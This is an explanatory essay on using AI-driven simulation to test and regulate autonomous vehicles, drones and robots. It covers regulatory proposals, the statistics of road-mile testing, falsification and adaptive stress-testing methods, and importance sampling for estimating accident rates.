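# Using AI to test and regulate autonomous systems

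## What is the proposal, and what problem is it meant to solve?

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task while active. Public authorities have long used separate procedures for vehicles and drivers. Vehicles must meet physical standards, such as a maximum stopping distance. Drivers must pass a theory test and a short drive with an examiner. The examiner assumes that someone who handles a few ordinary manoeuvres will cope with the rest of traffic much as other people do. An ADS is both a vehicle and a driver, and neither procedure gives much evidence of how its software will behave in situations outside the test.

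One proposal for closing that gap is to have software do much of the checking. Regulators would run programs that generate traffic situations, test the driving system in them by simulation, and compare its behaviour with a definition of safety precise enough for a computer to apply. Some of those programs would themselves use AI. Advocates of the proposal first made the case for cars, but the same reasoning extends to drones, ships and mobile robots.

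### The 2018 essay

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a four-lane road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with a human safety driver behind the wheel, and hers was the first recorded death of a pedestrian in a collision with a self-driving car. Ten days later, Slate published *Analog Regulators Can’t Keep Up With the Digital Age* in its technology series, Future Tense. The essay is almost certainly by Zac Townsend. Slate's index *Recently in Self-Driving Cars* lists a piece by him from 28 March, though under a different headline. The essayist also describes himself as California's inaugural chief data officer, and Techwire, a news site on government technology, interviewed Townsend as the first holder of that post.

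Townsend objects to how agencies were writing rules for driverless cars. They used their usual process of internal discussion, expert evidence and public comment, which produced legal text for humans to apply. He points out that the human driving test is a proxy. Steering round cones is a good sign that a person will manage on the road, but not that another kind of intelligence will. Developers were quoting miles driven, but Townsend would rather know how many unusual situations a car can handle, such as drunk students stopping in the middle of a crosswalk, a worker holding a stop/slow sign, or a one-lane bridge with a car coming the other way.

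Townsend therefore wants governments to own what he calls robot testers and robot regulators. Their software would generate scenarios and define "the acceptable range of responses", building up a statistical definition of safety over a very wide range of contexts. Regulators and carmakers would first have to agree on a common language in which their software could exchange information. Rule-making and testing would take place in an open, public system so that companies, experts and citizens could spot errors. Legislatures would authorise and fund new offices inside departments of transportation, where regulators and software engineers would work together. Townsend wants "technologists as regulators" in these offices, in contrast to the federal government's existing software teams, 18F and the United States Digital Service, which rebuild websites.

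Two of his claims go too far. He writes that testing with robot drivers can come much closer to "total verification", and that the obstacle is the mindset of regulators and the public rather than the technology. Rough arithmetic counts against the first claim. If a street crossing is described by ten parameters, each with ten possible values, there are ten billion versions of it. Ten thousand computers, each running one version a second, would finish in under twelve days. With five more parameters, they would need about 3,000 years. Testers therefore have to choose which versions to run, and choosing well is a technical problem that a change of mindset would not solve.

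### AI Guardians

Townsend took the idea of oversight software from the sociologist Amitai Etzioni and his son Oren, a computer scientist. Their 2016 paper, *Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values*, proposed second-order programs called AI Guardians, which would check whether working AI systems had strayed from their programmers' guidelines and bring back those that had. They argued that people could not do this alone because the systems keep learning after launch, are opaque even to specialists, and make more and more choices without a human.

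The proposal describes several types of AI system, mostly by example. An interrogator would determine whether a company's drones kept crashing because of sabotage, a design flaw or a fault in the software controlling them. An auditor would review the recommendations of a hospital system that helps choose treatments for intensive-care patients. A monitor in a self-driving car would make sure that the car did not learn to speed by copying human drivers. An enforcer would warn a military contractor that had been hacked repeatedly and, if the contractor ignored the warnings, alert its clients or suspend its clearance. The ethics bot differs from the others because it serves the user instead of the law. It would infer a person's moral preferences from their past conduct and pass them on to the machines the person owns.

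None of these is quite a robot tester, since the Etzionis' guardians monitor systems in use or investigate them afterwards, whereas Townsend relies mostly on testing with generated scenarios. The difference matters because the Etzionis' first reason fits today's cars badly, as these cars do not rewrite their own software on the road. Engineers train a driving system's neural networks in a data centre, fix the result, test it and release it as a version. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, describes such a cycle in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*. The company selects data from its fleet, retrains its models, and validates them in simulation and then against its safety framework. A fixed version can be tested before release, but test results for a system that changed itself every day would soon be out of date.

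Such a monitor exists, though a developer built it. Waymo reports that a separate AI-based layer in the car checks every path the driving software proposes against physical limits and traffic law, and blocks any that would break a limit or risk a collision.

The two proposals also differ on how capable the overseer must be. Townsend asks for AI as "sophisticated, dynamic, and responsive" as the system it tests. The Etzionis think a guardian needs to be only capable enough to avoid being outwitted. They compare it to a household circuit breaker, which is far simpler than the wiring it protects. A worked example shows that each view is right for a different task.

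### One pedestrian, and the terms

Suppose a car is driving itself at 50 km/h along a city street when a pedestrian steps out from behind a van at the kerb, 30 metres ahead. The car's automated driving system (ADS) is the system under test, meaning the autonomous system whose behaviour the tester is judging. Its operational design domain is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which it is designed to work. If that domain excludes heavy rain and it is raining heavily, the car should not be driving itself, and the tester should check whether the ADS detects that it is outside its domain.

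The step-out is a scenario, a description of a situation and how it unfolds over time, with parameters that a tester can vary. Here, these might be the gap, the walking speed, the light and the height of the van. A robot tester is software that generates such scenarios and runs them, usually on a simulation toolchain, the linked models and programs (vehicle, sensors, traffic, scoring) that produce a virtual test result.

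For illustration, if the ADS takes half a second to react and the brakes slow the car by 7 metres per second every second, the car stops in just under 21 metres and the pedestrian is safe. A human who took a second and a half to react would need almost 35 metres, and would hit the pedestrian at about 29 km/h. A reference driver model is a computer model of how a competent human would respond, used as a standard of comparison. The ADS does well against a model that takes a second and a half to react.

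A robot tester would keep shortening the gap until something went wrong, and at 20 metres the car hits the pedestrian. This search for at least one scenario in which the system breaks a stated requirement is called falsification. The collision may not be a fault in the car, because the reference driver would have hit the pedestrian too, and below about 14 metres braking alone could not have prevented a collision, however quick the reaction. But a careful driver might have slowed down before passing the van. The verdict depends on the test oracle, which is the rule, model or person that decides whether the behaviour in a test was acceptable. The car fails if the oracle forbids all collisions, but passes if it only has to perform as well as the reference driver.

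Engineers can write such requirements in temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must hold always, eventually or within a set time. An example is "Whenever a pedestrian enters the lane, the car starts to brake within half a second." A robot regulator is software that applies or helps to set the standard the system must meet to pass.

An AI tester that searches for failures encounters far more of them than an ordinary driver would, so its failure count can't be used directly as an accident rate. Importance sampling corrects for this by testing rare situations more often than they occur and then weighting the results by their natural frequency. The results are still of little use if the simulated camera detects a pedestrian at dusk whom the real camera would miss. The toolchain therefore needs a credibility assessment, which examines whether it is accurate enough for the conclusions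 that people draw from it. The results may then go into a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

The last term, common-cause failure, means that two supposedly separate safeguards fail for the same reason. This would happen if neither the car's training data nor the tester's scenarios included people pushing bicycles. In the Tempe crash, Herzberg had crossed most of the road when the car hit her, but Townsend, writing within days of it, described a pedestrian with a bike "jumping out in front of the car". A tester that generated only scenarios of pedestrians stepping out suddenly would have missed the situation that prompted the essay.

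The same example separates four jobs that Townsend runs together when he asks for software to generate scenarios, define acceptable responses and judge safety.

Generating tests means producing pedestrians, vans and light conditions that are realistic and revealing. His demand for a sophisticated tester makes sense here, because a simulated pedestrian who moves by simple, fixed rules would show little about how well a car predicts real ones.

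Judging behaviour can be much simpler. Software that tracks every position in a simulation needs no intelligence to detect a collision, and the Etzionis' circuit breaker is a fair model for that kind of check. Finer judgements require more intelligence. Waymo has built an AI Critic that looks for undesirable driving, from breaches of traffic law to uncomfortable braking, across millions of road miles a week and tens of billions of simulated miles. The company says that without the Critic, the driving software risks "grading its own homework". However, Waymo owns the Critic, and Townsend wanted a publicly owned grader.

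Defining the standard comes before either of these. Somebody has to decide whether the car should have slowed beside the van, delaying every passenger a little to reduce a small risk to anyone behind the van. A program can calculate that trade-off but has no authority to make it. Approval is a separate decision. If the car hits the pedestrian in three of 10,000 realistic versions of the scenario, an official must still decide whether that is good enough for this city, at night, without a safety driver, and must answer for the decision. When someone claims that AI can regulate AI, it helps to ask which of the four jobs they mean, because evidence about one carries over poorly to the others.

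### Why road miles are not enough

The obvious alternative to using AI to test autonomous cars is to let them drive and count the accidents. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the research institute RAND Corporation, calculates how long that would take.

Assume that a system causes deaths at a constant rate r per mile and that what happens on one mile does not affect the next. The chance of driving n miles without a death is then (1 − r)ⁿ, which for a very small r is almost exactly e^(−rn). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below r, a tester needs a run so long that a system as bad as r would get through it cleanly only one time in twenty. Setting e^(−rn) equal to 0.05 and solving for n gives:

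n = −ln(0.05) / r ≈ 3.0 / r

American drivers were causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that they are at least as safe, autonomous vehicles would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death, according to the RAND study cited in *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, an engineering.com article. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

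That is the minimum, since one death along the way raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, and a second raises it to about 578 million. Even then the tester has shown only that the system is no worse than the average human. To estimate a death rate near the human one to within 20%, the tester needs to observe about 96 deaths, because the relative error shrinks only with the square root of the count. That would take about 8.8 billion miles, or four centuries of driving for the hundred cars. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone cannot provide sufficient evidence of safety, at least for deaths and injuries. According to GlobalSpec, an engineering news service, they suggested supplementing it with methods including accelerated testing, simulators, mathematical modelling and scenario testing. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) adds that it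 may be impossible to gauge safety accurately until a great many of the vehicles are already on the road.

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles. Waymo now claims over 200 million with no human driver. At average human rates, 200 million miles would result in about 154 injuries. If a fleet caused half that number, chance could not plausibly explain the difference. That many miles can therefore support a firm claim about injuries, provided that the comparison uses similar roads and hours and the same definition of an injury. Waymo says its safety data show that its cars are already making roads safer, but it gives no counts of crashes, injuries or deaths in that account.

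Even if the fleet had caused no deaths in 200 million miles, the 95% upper limit on its death rate would be 1.5 per 100 million miles, still above the human average that Kalra and Paddock used. We could be about 89% confident that the fleet's rate was below that average. This is decent evidence, and far more than anyone had in 2018, but it falls short of the usual 95% threshold.

Software updates weaken it further. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025) quotes a mailing-list post on system safety by Lorenzo Strigini, a software reliability specialist, who points out that the RAND argument assumes neither the system nor the way people use it changes. But a fleet accumulates 200 million miles over many successive software versions and in a growing number of places. Waymo drives millions of miles a week. At four million miles a week, a single version would take 69 weeks to reach 275 million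 miles, and a developer that continually retrains its models will not keep one version unchanged for that long.

Most of the driving record still applies after an update if the developer can show that the change leaves the risk no higher. Road data can't show this, because the new version has barely driven. The natural way to do it is to run the old and new versions through a large set of scenarios and look for cases that have got worse. This seems to be the strongest practical reason for a robot tester today. The 2018 essay gave a different reason, at a time when there were hardly any miles to count.

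### Why ordinary safety rules struggle

One legal argument for using simulation to assess cars, ships and drones is that regulators cannot judge these systems by their design or by one good test. If they could, the shortage of driving miles would matter less.

Technical rules specify the design itself, as many machinery standards do, and they work where engineers agree on what a safe design looks like. Driving systems combine hundreds or thousands of hardware and software components, and different combinations of cameras, radar and lidar (laser ranging) may drive equally well, so a rule that required one combination would lock in an immature technology without making it safer. Engineering margins also help less, because software has no equivalent of making a beam thicker so that it holds more weight. The behaviour of a neural network also depends on its training data in ways that no design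 rule can capture. Technical rules are still useful in limited cases, such as requirements on what sensors must be able to detect.

Performance rules test how a system behaves instead of prescribing its design. They need something to measure, a way of measuring it and a pass mark. Specifying these can take a lot of work. The European Union's rules on vehicle emissions in real driving fill 103 pages of dense technical text, even though the thing to measure, exhaust emissions, is obvious and a single stylised drive can represent all others. No single drive is enough to test safety, because accidents must be avoided in circumstances that nobody has listed, and a small change in a neural network's input can produce a large change in its output. Testing only the worst case does not help either, because engineers cannot reliably guess what it is. For example, few would have predicted that Tesla's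 software would mistake the moon for a yellow traffic light, as it has done.

Regulators could instead supervise how a company designs and tests its products. But a software flaw can be present in every car in a fleet, so one that good procedure failed to catch could cause a cluster of accidents before anyone recalled the cars. The remaining option is to run a very large number of varied tests before release, at least hundreds of thousands, and only simulation can provide them affordably.

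This is a convincing argument against relying on any single test, but a weaker argument that simulation will work. Many simulators have concentrated on modelling where the cars are, which is much easier than modelling how a camera or radar responds to the world. A regulator that tests only the planning software, by giving it a perfect map of its surroundings, learns nothing about whether the car will fail to see a pedestrian. Agencies that can't afford enough engineers may also end up borrowing the industry's own simulators, which would give them Townsend's method without the public ownership he wanted. The case against supervising procedures is also weaker than it appears, since somebody must still check how the company built its simulator.

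### Staged approval as an alternative

In *Regulating Autonomous Vehicles* (2018), Alex John London and David Danks, philosophers at Carnegie Mellon University, argue that a performance standard presupposes a known context of operation. Cruise control can have such a standard because the driver decides when the road suits it. An autonomous vehicle has to identify the context for itself, and its designers cannot list all the contexts in advance. London and Danks see a closer parallel in medicine, where a new drug also enters a complicated and changing environment before anyone fully knows when or why it works.

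They propose that a regulator approve an "ensemble", which consists of the hardware, the software, and the models and constraints that specify where the vehicle can be expected to work. They give the example of a delivery truck that runs between an airport and a few depots on controlled roads. Sending the same truck to arbitrary addresses in a city, or changing its code, would create a new ensemble that needs its own evaluation.

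Testing then proceeds in stages. Early-phase testing takes place in simulation and on closed sites, where developers systematically vary conditions to find where performance breaks down. Transitional testing moves to real roads under close monitoring, starting in easy conditions and deliberately adding difficulty. London and Danks call a claim of two million accident-free miles at this stage "relatively uninformative" without an account of the contexts in which the vehicle drove them. In confirmatory testing, the vehicle operates in uncontrolled conditions, at first under trained engineers, for long enough to measure its reliability. Monitoring continues after approval, as it does for medicines. An agency like the US Food and Drug Administration would run the process. It could keep vehicles off the market, limit approval to the contexts in which they had met its benchmarks, require changes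 later, and compel companies to disclose all their data while protecting trade secrets.

London and Danks concede that the proposal would be more invasive than current vehicle regulation and would probably slow some development, and that the industry might capture the agency. They also admit that other road users, unlike patients in a trial, never consented to take part. They answer that some learning on public roads is unavoidable, and that an agency with the power to stop the experiment is better than none.

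The main objection to relying on simulation is that it cannot produce situations that nobody has provided for. An automated tester can vary the pedestrian and the van without limit, but it will not produce a horse-drawn carriage if nobody has put one in its library. London and Danks propose introducing vehicles to real roads gradually, because unlisted situations turn up there. Waymo, which has done more simulated driving than almost anyone, agrees with them on this point and insists that nothing replaces fully autonomous miles.

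Simulation has the advantage over staged trials for rare harms. London and Danks suggest benchmarks such as hours driven without human intervention or a tolerable accident rate. But Kalra and Paddock's calculations show that deaths are so rare that measuring their rate takes an impractical amount of driving, and the measurement would have to be repeated in each context and after each code change. The drug analogy is also weakest here, because an autonomous system's software can change after approval, whereas a drug stays the same. A staged system would therefore have to rely on simulation for anything too rare to observe in a trial of reasonable length. London and Danks allow for this. They expect that an agency with years of disclosed test data would learn which situations are hard, and could eventually build simulation environments for developers to share.

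## How does a program search for situations in which a driving system fails?

A testing program can run only a tiny share of the possible versions of a scenario, so it matters a lot how it picks them. The simplest method is to pick at random, but a mature driving system handles nearly every situation, so most random runs won't reveal a failure. Falsification programs usually do better. Such a program sets the parameters of a scenario, simulates it, scores how close the run came to breaking the requirement, and uses the score to choose the next parameters. It repeats this until it finds a failure or uses up its allotted runs.

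### A crossing with two parameters

Suppose a car is 250 metres from a pedestrian crossing and approaching at a steady 50 km/h, so it would arrive after 18 seconds. A pedestrian is waiting three metres from the car's lane. The tester controls how fast the pedestrian walks and when they set off, within the first 30 seconds. As in the earlier example, the car takes half a second to react to a pedestrian in its lane and needs just under 21 metres in total to stop. The car fails if it drives onto the crossing once the pedestrian has stepped into its lane.

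The car fails if the pedestrian enters the lane between about 16.5 and 18 seconds. The car has room to stop if the pedestrian enters earlier, and has already gone past if they enter later. On a graph of the pedestrian's departure time and walking speed, the failures form a narrow band, because someone who sets off early and walks slowly can reach the lane at the same time as someone who sets off late and walks quickly.

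At any ordinary walking speed, about one start time in 20 falls inside the band. A random search therefore needs 20 runs on average to find a failure, and has a 36% chance of finding none in its first 20. A guided search can score each run by the car's spare stopping distance when the pedestrian enters the lane or, if the car has already passed, by its distance beyond the crossing. A lower score means the run came closer to failure.

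| Run | Pedestrian sets off | Walking speed | Car when the pedestrian enters the lane | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 s | 1.0 m/s | 139 m before the crossing | 118 m |
| 2 | 9 s | 1.0 m/s | 83 m before | 63 m |
| 3 | 13 s | 1.0 m/s | 28 m before | 7 m |
| 4 | 17 s | 1.0 m/s | 28 m past | 28 m |
| 5 | 13 s | 0.8 m/s | 17 m before | failure |

Later start times improve the score until run 4, where the start is too late. The search then goes back to the best start time and changes the walking speed instead, which produces a failure in run 5. A real search would take a few more runs, because more of its changes would make the score worse.

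The saving is small with two parameters but grows quickly as more are added. If a failure needed four independent coincidences, each with a chance of one in 20, a random search would take 160,000 runs on average. A guided search could find the four one at a time, as long as the score improved with each. A tester that recorded only passes and failures would have learned nothing from the first four runs in the table.

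Guided searches don't always beat random ones. In *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) repeated a study in which a guided method had beaten random testing of driving systems. The method combined reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which choices earn the most reward, with a search that pursued several requirements at once. The replication did not confirm the method's advantage. The researchers then redesigned the learning program around the states and actions involved in testing a driving system, and the new version did beat random testing, though they say more complex scenarios need further study. Anyone who buys or builds a testing tool should therefore compare it with a random search that uses the same amount of computing.

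### Adaptive stress testing

In the crossing example, the tester fixes everything before the run begins, but real pedestrians hesitate, speed up and change direction in response to what they see. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) therefore treats testing as a sequential decision problem. At each time step the tester chooses a disturbance, meaning any random influence on the environment, such as a gust of wind, a pedestrian's change of speed or an error in a sensor reading. The system under test responds, the simulation moves forward one step, and the tester chooses again.

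Lee and colleagues also change the goal of the search. A tester with this much freedom can nearly always cause a crash, for instance by making an oncoming car swerve into the lane at the last moment. Conventional falsification looks for the most severe violation it can find, whereas adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure. This requires a model, which experts can write or a program can learn from data, of the probability p(x | s) of each disturbance x in each state s. Among all the sequences that end in failure, the tester tries to find the one that maximises the product

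p(x₀ | s₀) × p(x₁ | s₁) × p(x₂ | s₂) × …

The reward that steers the search has three parts:

- at every step, the logarithm of the probability of the chosen disturbance;
- at the end of a run without a failure, a penalty equal to the miss distance, which measures how far the run was from failing;
- at the end of a run with a failure, a fixed bonus.

The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the failing run with the highest total is also the most probable one. Suppose two runs of ten steps both end in a collision. In the first, every step has a probability of 0.5, so the logarithms add up to −6.9. The second has nine such steps and a sudden lurch into the road with a probability of 0.001, so its total is −13.1 and the search ranks it lower. The bonus and the penalty have to be large enough to outweigh these sums. Otherwise the tester could get the highest reward by choosing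 ordinary disturbances and never causing a failure.

Lee and colleagues search with Monte Carlo tree search, a form of reinforcement learning that builds up a branching record of the choices it has tried. At each branch it picks the disturbance with the highest value of

Q(s, x) + c √(ln N(s) / N(s, x))

Q(s, x) is the average total reward so far after choosing disturbance x at point s. N(s) is the number of visits to that point, N(s, x) is the number of times the search has tried x there, and c sets the weight of the second term. That term is large for disturbances the search has rarely tried, which keeps the search from settling on the first promising branch. When the search reaches a point with no record, it finishes the run with random choices and updates the averages.

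This kind of search doesn't require access to the driving system's internal workings, so a regulator could in principle run one on a company's software without seeing its source code.

### Near-collisions between aircraft

Lee and colleagues applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, which the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing to replace an older collision-avoidance system called TCAS. Both systems tell pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. They defined a failure as a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other.

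The agency supplied ACAS X as a compiled program with its internal state hidden. The search therefore chose disturbances indirectly, by setting the seed of the simulator's random number generator at each step. The same sequence of seeds always produces the same encounter, so the search could return to any earlier point by replaying the seeds up to that point, and engineers could replay every failure. The simulated pilots obeyed their first instruction after five seconds and each later one after three. The search mostly controlled how they flew when they were not obeying an instruction.

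The search found 18 near-collisions in 100 encounters between two aircraft and 25 in 100 encounters between three. Random simulation of two-aircraft encounters, with the same computing time, found none. These figures are not accident rates, partly because the encounters began in positions likely to lead to trouble. Lee and colleagues note that in the other 82 two-aircraft encounters, either no near-collision was possible or the search missed it. There is no way to tell which, so those encounters can't be counted as safe. Falsification can handle the full software but can never prove that it is safe. Formal verification can prove that a failure is impossible, but it usually has to work on a simplified model of the system.

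In some of the failures, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before a pilot responded, so a pilot told to climb began climbing from below the other aircraft. In some three-aircraft encounters, ACAS X told all three to climb at the same rate, so they drew closer without gaining any vertical separation, because the system coordinates aircraft only in pairs. The developers already knew of this problem and were working on it, which is good evidence that the search finds real design flaws, though not that it finds new ones.

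An extension of the method runs two systems side by side on the same seeds and rewards the search for finding runs in which only one fails. For each system, Lee and colleagues searched 2,700 encounters for runs in which it alone failed, keeping the ten best runs from each encounter. They found 28 such failures for ACAS X and 39 for TCAS. ACAS X is safer overall, but it alerts pilots later to avoid unnecessary alarms, which can be a disadvantage when aircraft are climbing or descending fast. The same method could compare a driving system before and after a software update.

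### Simulated cars at a crosswalk

In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019) applied the method to a simulated car approaching a crosswalk at 25 miles an hour. A simple driving model, which they had adapted to brake for pedestrians, controlled the car. At each step the tester set each pedestrian's acceleration and added errors to the car's measurements of the pedestrian's position and velocity. If a run ended without a collision, the tester lost 10,000 points, plus 1,000 for each metre between the car and the nearest pedestrian at the end.

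The search found collisions in all three layouts the researchers tried. In two of them the pedestrian was to blame, so the car's designers had nothing to fix. In the third, the car was at fault because it ignored pedestrians until they were in the road, and the remedy was to make it look beyond the kerb. Koren and colleagues had built the model and already knew about this weakness. The study therefore shows that the method can expose a known flaw in a very simple driving system, but not that it can find an unknown flaw in a commercial one. "Likely" also has a narrow meaning in these results, because the researchers assumed a pedestrian who on average keeps a steady course whatever the car does.

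Koren and colleagues also replaced tree search with a neural network that learned to choose disturbances. In every layout, the network found a more probable collision than tree search did. They report that it needed less than 1% as many simulation steps, but this does not match their figures for the layout in which the car was at fault, where the network took 800,000 steps and tree search 1.85 million. They had also multiplied the tree-search counts by 100 to allow for repeated runs, and a single tree search reached a collision in that layout after only about 18,500 steps. So the network's advantage in speed is less certain than its advantage in finding likely failures.

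### A drone and a legged robot

A tester can also start from a real event. MazraehKhatiri (2026), in *Simulation-Based Testing and Runtime Monitoring for Autonomous Robotic Systems*, describes Surrealist, a program designed to rebuild a real drone flight in simulation and then make the situation harder. Its search resembles the one in the crossing example. It moves, resizes or rotates an obstacle and keeps any change that improves the score. It doubles its step size when several steps in the same direction have helped, and halves it when neither direction helps.

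For the rebuilding test, a real drone flew around a 12-metre cargo container. Surrealist used the flight log to search for a simulated obstacle that would make a simulated drone fly the same path. It searched from two starting guesses. The largest gap between the simulated and real paths fell from 6.9 metres to about 1.1 metres in one search, and from 2.3 metres to about 1.1 metres in the other. By another measure, the simulated flights matched the real one about as closely as repeated simulations of one scenario matched each other.

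For the harder test, a simulated drone began with a safe route that kept it 3.4 metres from a building-sized obstacle. Surrealist added a second obstacle and searched for a position that would bring the drone close to a collision. It needed about 37 placements on average, each simulated ten times. In the resulting tests, the drone crashed in 25% of runs and came closer than the 1.5-metre safety margin in 84%. The experiment compared these tests with the safe starting point, not with randomly placed obstacles. It also started from a purely simulated mission rather than the rebuilt flight, so it tested the two halves of the method separately.

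The same researcher, publishing as Khatiri, then took Surrealist to ANYbotics, a Swiss company whose four-legged ANYmal robots inspect industrial plants. *Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems* (Khatiri, Viña Barrientos and colleagues, 2025) compares two experimental navigation algorithms. Surrealist turned five hand-made layouts, such as narrow corridors and cluttered spaces, into 429 tests aimed at the older algorithm. That algorithm guided the robot to its goal in 40.3% of the tests, and the newer one did so in 71.2%.

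That comparison favors the newer algorithm, because the search had selected tests that were hard for the older one. Khatiri and colleagues therefore generated another 422 tests aimed at the newer algorithm. It still succeeded in 68.3% of them, a much higher rate than the older algorithm achieved on the tests aimed at it.

ANYbotics engineers then used Surrealist for six months to test their released software and four candidates to replace it. The company kept the performance results confidential, so the published evidence is a survey of eight engineers. All eight rated the program effective or very effective at finding previously unknown failures, and the team now treats it as an essential check before release. Surrealist made physical trials more productive but did not replace them. Physical trials of the released software revealed two new types of failure, which the engineers then used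 Surrealist to reproduce in simulation.

### Crashes that no driver could avoid

The most common complaint about these searches is that they produce impossible tests. In the crossing example, for two-thirds of the interval in which the car fails, the pedestrian steps out when the car is already within the 14 metres it needs for braking alone. The failure in run 5 is useful because a quicker reaction would have prevented it, but a tester that counts all failures equally will mostly report ones that braking could not have prevented. Favouring likely failures only partly solves this, because pedestrians sometimes step out too late for anyone to stop.

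Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, changed what counts as a failure. They used Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal rules that specify safe distances and how a car must respond when a distance becomes unsafe. A collision counted only if the car had broken these rules for more than a set share of the run, so the results depend on how well the rules define proper driving. They trained one tester with the original reward and one with the new reward, then sampled 1,000 sequences of disturbances from each. The original tester mostly found collisions in which the car was blameless, such as a pedestrian walking into its side. In every collision the new tester found, the car had broken the rules, in most cases for over a quarter of the run. In one, sensor errors kept the car from stopping for a pedestrian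 who had walked out in front of it.

Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, argue that most methods for generating critical tests ignore what the vehicle is physically able to do, and so reject systems unfairly. They want testers to use only situations that the vehicle could resolve with some feasible manoeuvre. They also warn against tests that are too easy to distinguish a careful car from a reckless one, such as a test where the car can pass a distant green light without changing speed.

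Li and colleagues also found that most of the eight openly available autopilots they tested could pass a hard test but fail an easier version of it. Testers commonly assume that this won't happen. In the crossing example, a car that stops for a pedestrian who enters its lane at 16.4 seconds might hit one who enters at 12. A search that goes straight to the hardest cases would miss that failure, so a tester should use some runs on situations that look easy.

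### Many copies of one failure

Small changes to a collision usually produce another collision, so a search that has found one tends to keep finding versions of it. A tester that reports 1,000 failures may have found only one fault. Corso and colleagues saw this in a scenario with two cars and two pedestrians. The original method kept producing versions of a scene in which the leading car had stopped well before the crosswalk and a pedestrian walked up to it.

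Their solution was a bonus for novelty. They divide the paths from two failures into n matching segments, find the centre of each segment, and average the distances between the matching centres:

D = (1/n) × (‖c₁ − c₁′‖ + ‖c₂ − c₂′‖ + … + ‖cₙ − cₙ′‖)

The search program receives a larger reward for a new failure the more its path differs from those of earlier failures. Corso and colleagues report that their changes to the reward led to a larger and more varied set of failures. But the same software bug can produce paths of different shapes, so a person still has to trace the causes. Lee and colleagues, for example, sorted by hand the near-collisions that their search found.

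In an international drone-testing competition that uses Surrealist as its baseline, entrants write programs that place obstacles in the path of a simulated drone. The 2025 rules limited each program to 20 tests and gave separate scores for the failures they caused and for how much the obstacle layouts differed. MazraehKhatiri reports that the first two editions attracted 11 programs, with methods ranging from evolutionary search to large language models. A regulator could adopt the same rules, since a short list of distinct faults is more useful to it than thousands of variations on one.

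### Failures that belong to the simulator

A search finds failures caused by mistakes in the simulator as readily as those caused by mistakes in the system under test. In some of the ACAS X near-collisions, an aircraft in level flight suddenly accelerated up or down towards another as the two were about to pass. In service, ACAS X warns pilots about nearby traffic well before it tells them to manoeuvre, but the simulator did not model the effect of those warnings. Lee and colleagues concluded that such failures were even rarer than their probability model implied. They also noted that redesigning ACAS X to prevent these failures would have meant more alerts for pilots. An engineer who trusted the simulator completely could therefore have made the system worse.

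The same test can, by chance, end in a crash on one run and not on the next, so Surrealist repeats each test. A later version of the ANYmal tests cut the time for 400 scenarios from over four hours to under ten minutes. It reports the share of scenarios with at least one collision as well as the average collision rate, because an average alone can hide a rare crash. Repetition does not help with errors that occur in every run. The ANYbotics engineers were mainly concerned about perception, since their simulator left out sensor noise and used oversimplified obstacles. Only physical tests can show how much these simplifications change the results.

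## Can deliberately hard tests still give a true accident rate?

A falsification program's failure count can't serve as an accident rate because it depends on how aggressively the program steers the simulated traffic. *TeraSim* (2025), a paper on a University of Michigan traffic simulator, points out that hand-picked hard scenarios can't supply an accident rate either, because they don't follow the frequencies of real driving. Importance sampling can give a true rate from hard tests if the tester knows how much more often each situation occurs in the test than on the road.

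### One dangerous cut-in

Suppose another car swerves dangerously into the gap ahead once every 10,000 km of ordinary driving. The system under test crashes in 1% of these cut-ins and never otherwise, so its true rate is one crash per million km.

An ordinary simulation would produce cut-ins at their natural frequency. As in the road-miles calculation, precision depends on the number of crashes observed, and a standard error of 10% requires about 100. At one crash per million km, the simulation would need 100 million runs of one km each.

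If the tester now puts a cut-in into half of 20,000 runs, and the system crashes in 1% of those, the test produces about 100 crashes. The raw rate, one crash per 200 km, is 5,000 times too high. A cut-in has a probability of 0.0001 per km on the road and 0.5 in the test, so the tester corrects the rate by counting each crash as 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002 of a crash. The 100 crashes then add up to 0.02, and dividing by 20,000 runs gives one crash per million km.

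The same correction works for any mixture of scenarios. Let P(x) be the probability of scenario x in ordinary traffic and q(x) its probability in the test. The tester draws n scenarios from q, sets c(x) to 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise, and calculates

crash rate ≈ (1/n) × [w(x₁)c(x₁) + w(x₂)c(x₂) + … + w(xₙ)c(xₙ)], where w(x) = P(x) / q(x)

This estimate is unbiased if q(x) is above zero for every scenario that can happen in ordinary traffic and end in a crash. "Unbiased" means that the average estimate over many repetitions of the whole test would equal the true rate. A single test can still give an estimate far from the true rate, especially if a few crashes have very large weights. The best choice of q generates each kind of crash roughly in proportion to its natural probability, which keeps the weights similar.

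*Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (Zhao, Lam and colleagues, 2016) applied the method to cars that change lanes in front of an automated vehicle. Using a model of lane changes built from a large database of real driving, it estimated that measuring the crash rate would take 47 million miles of simulated normal driving, compared with about 4,000 miles in the accelerated test. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles in Car-Following Maneuvers* (2016) extended the method to cases where the car ahead speeds up and brakes harder than usual.

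### Precise but wrong

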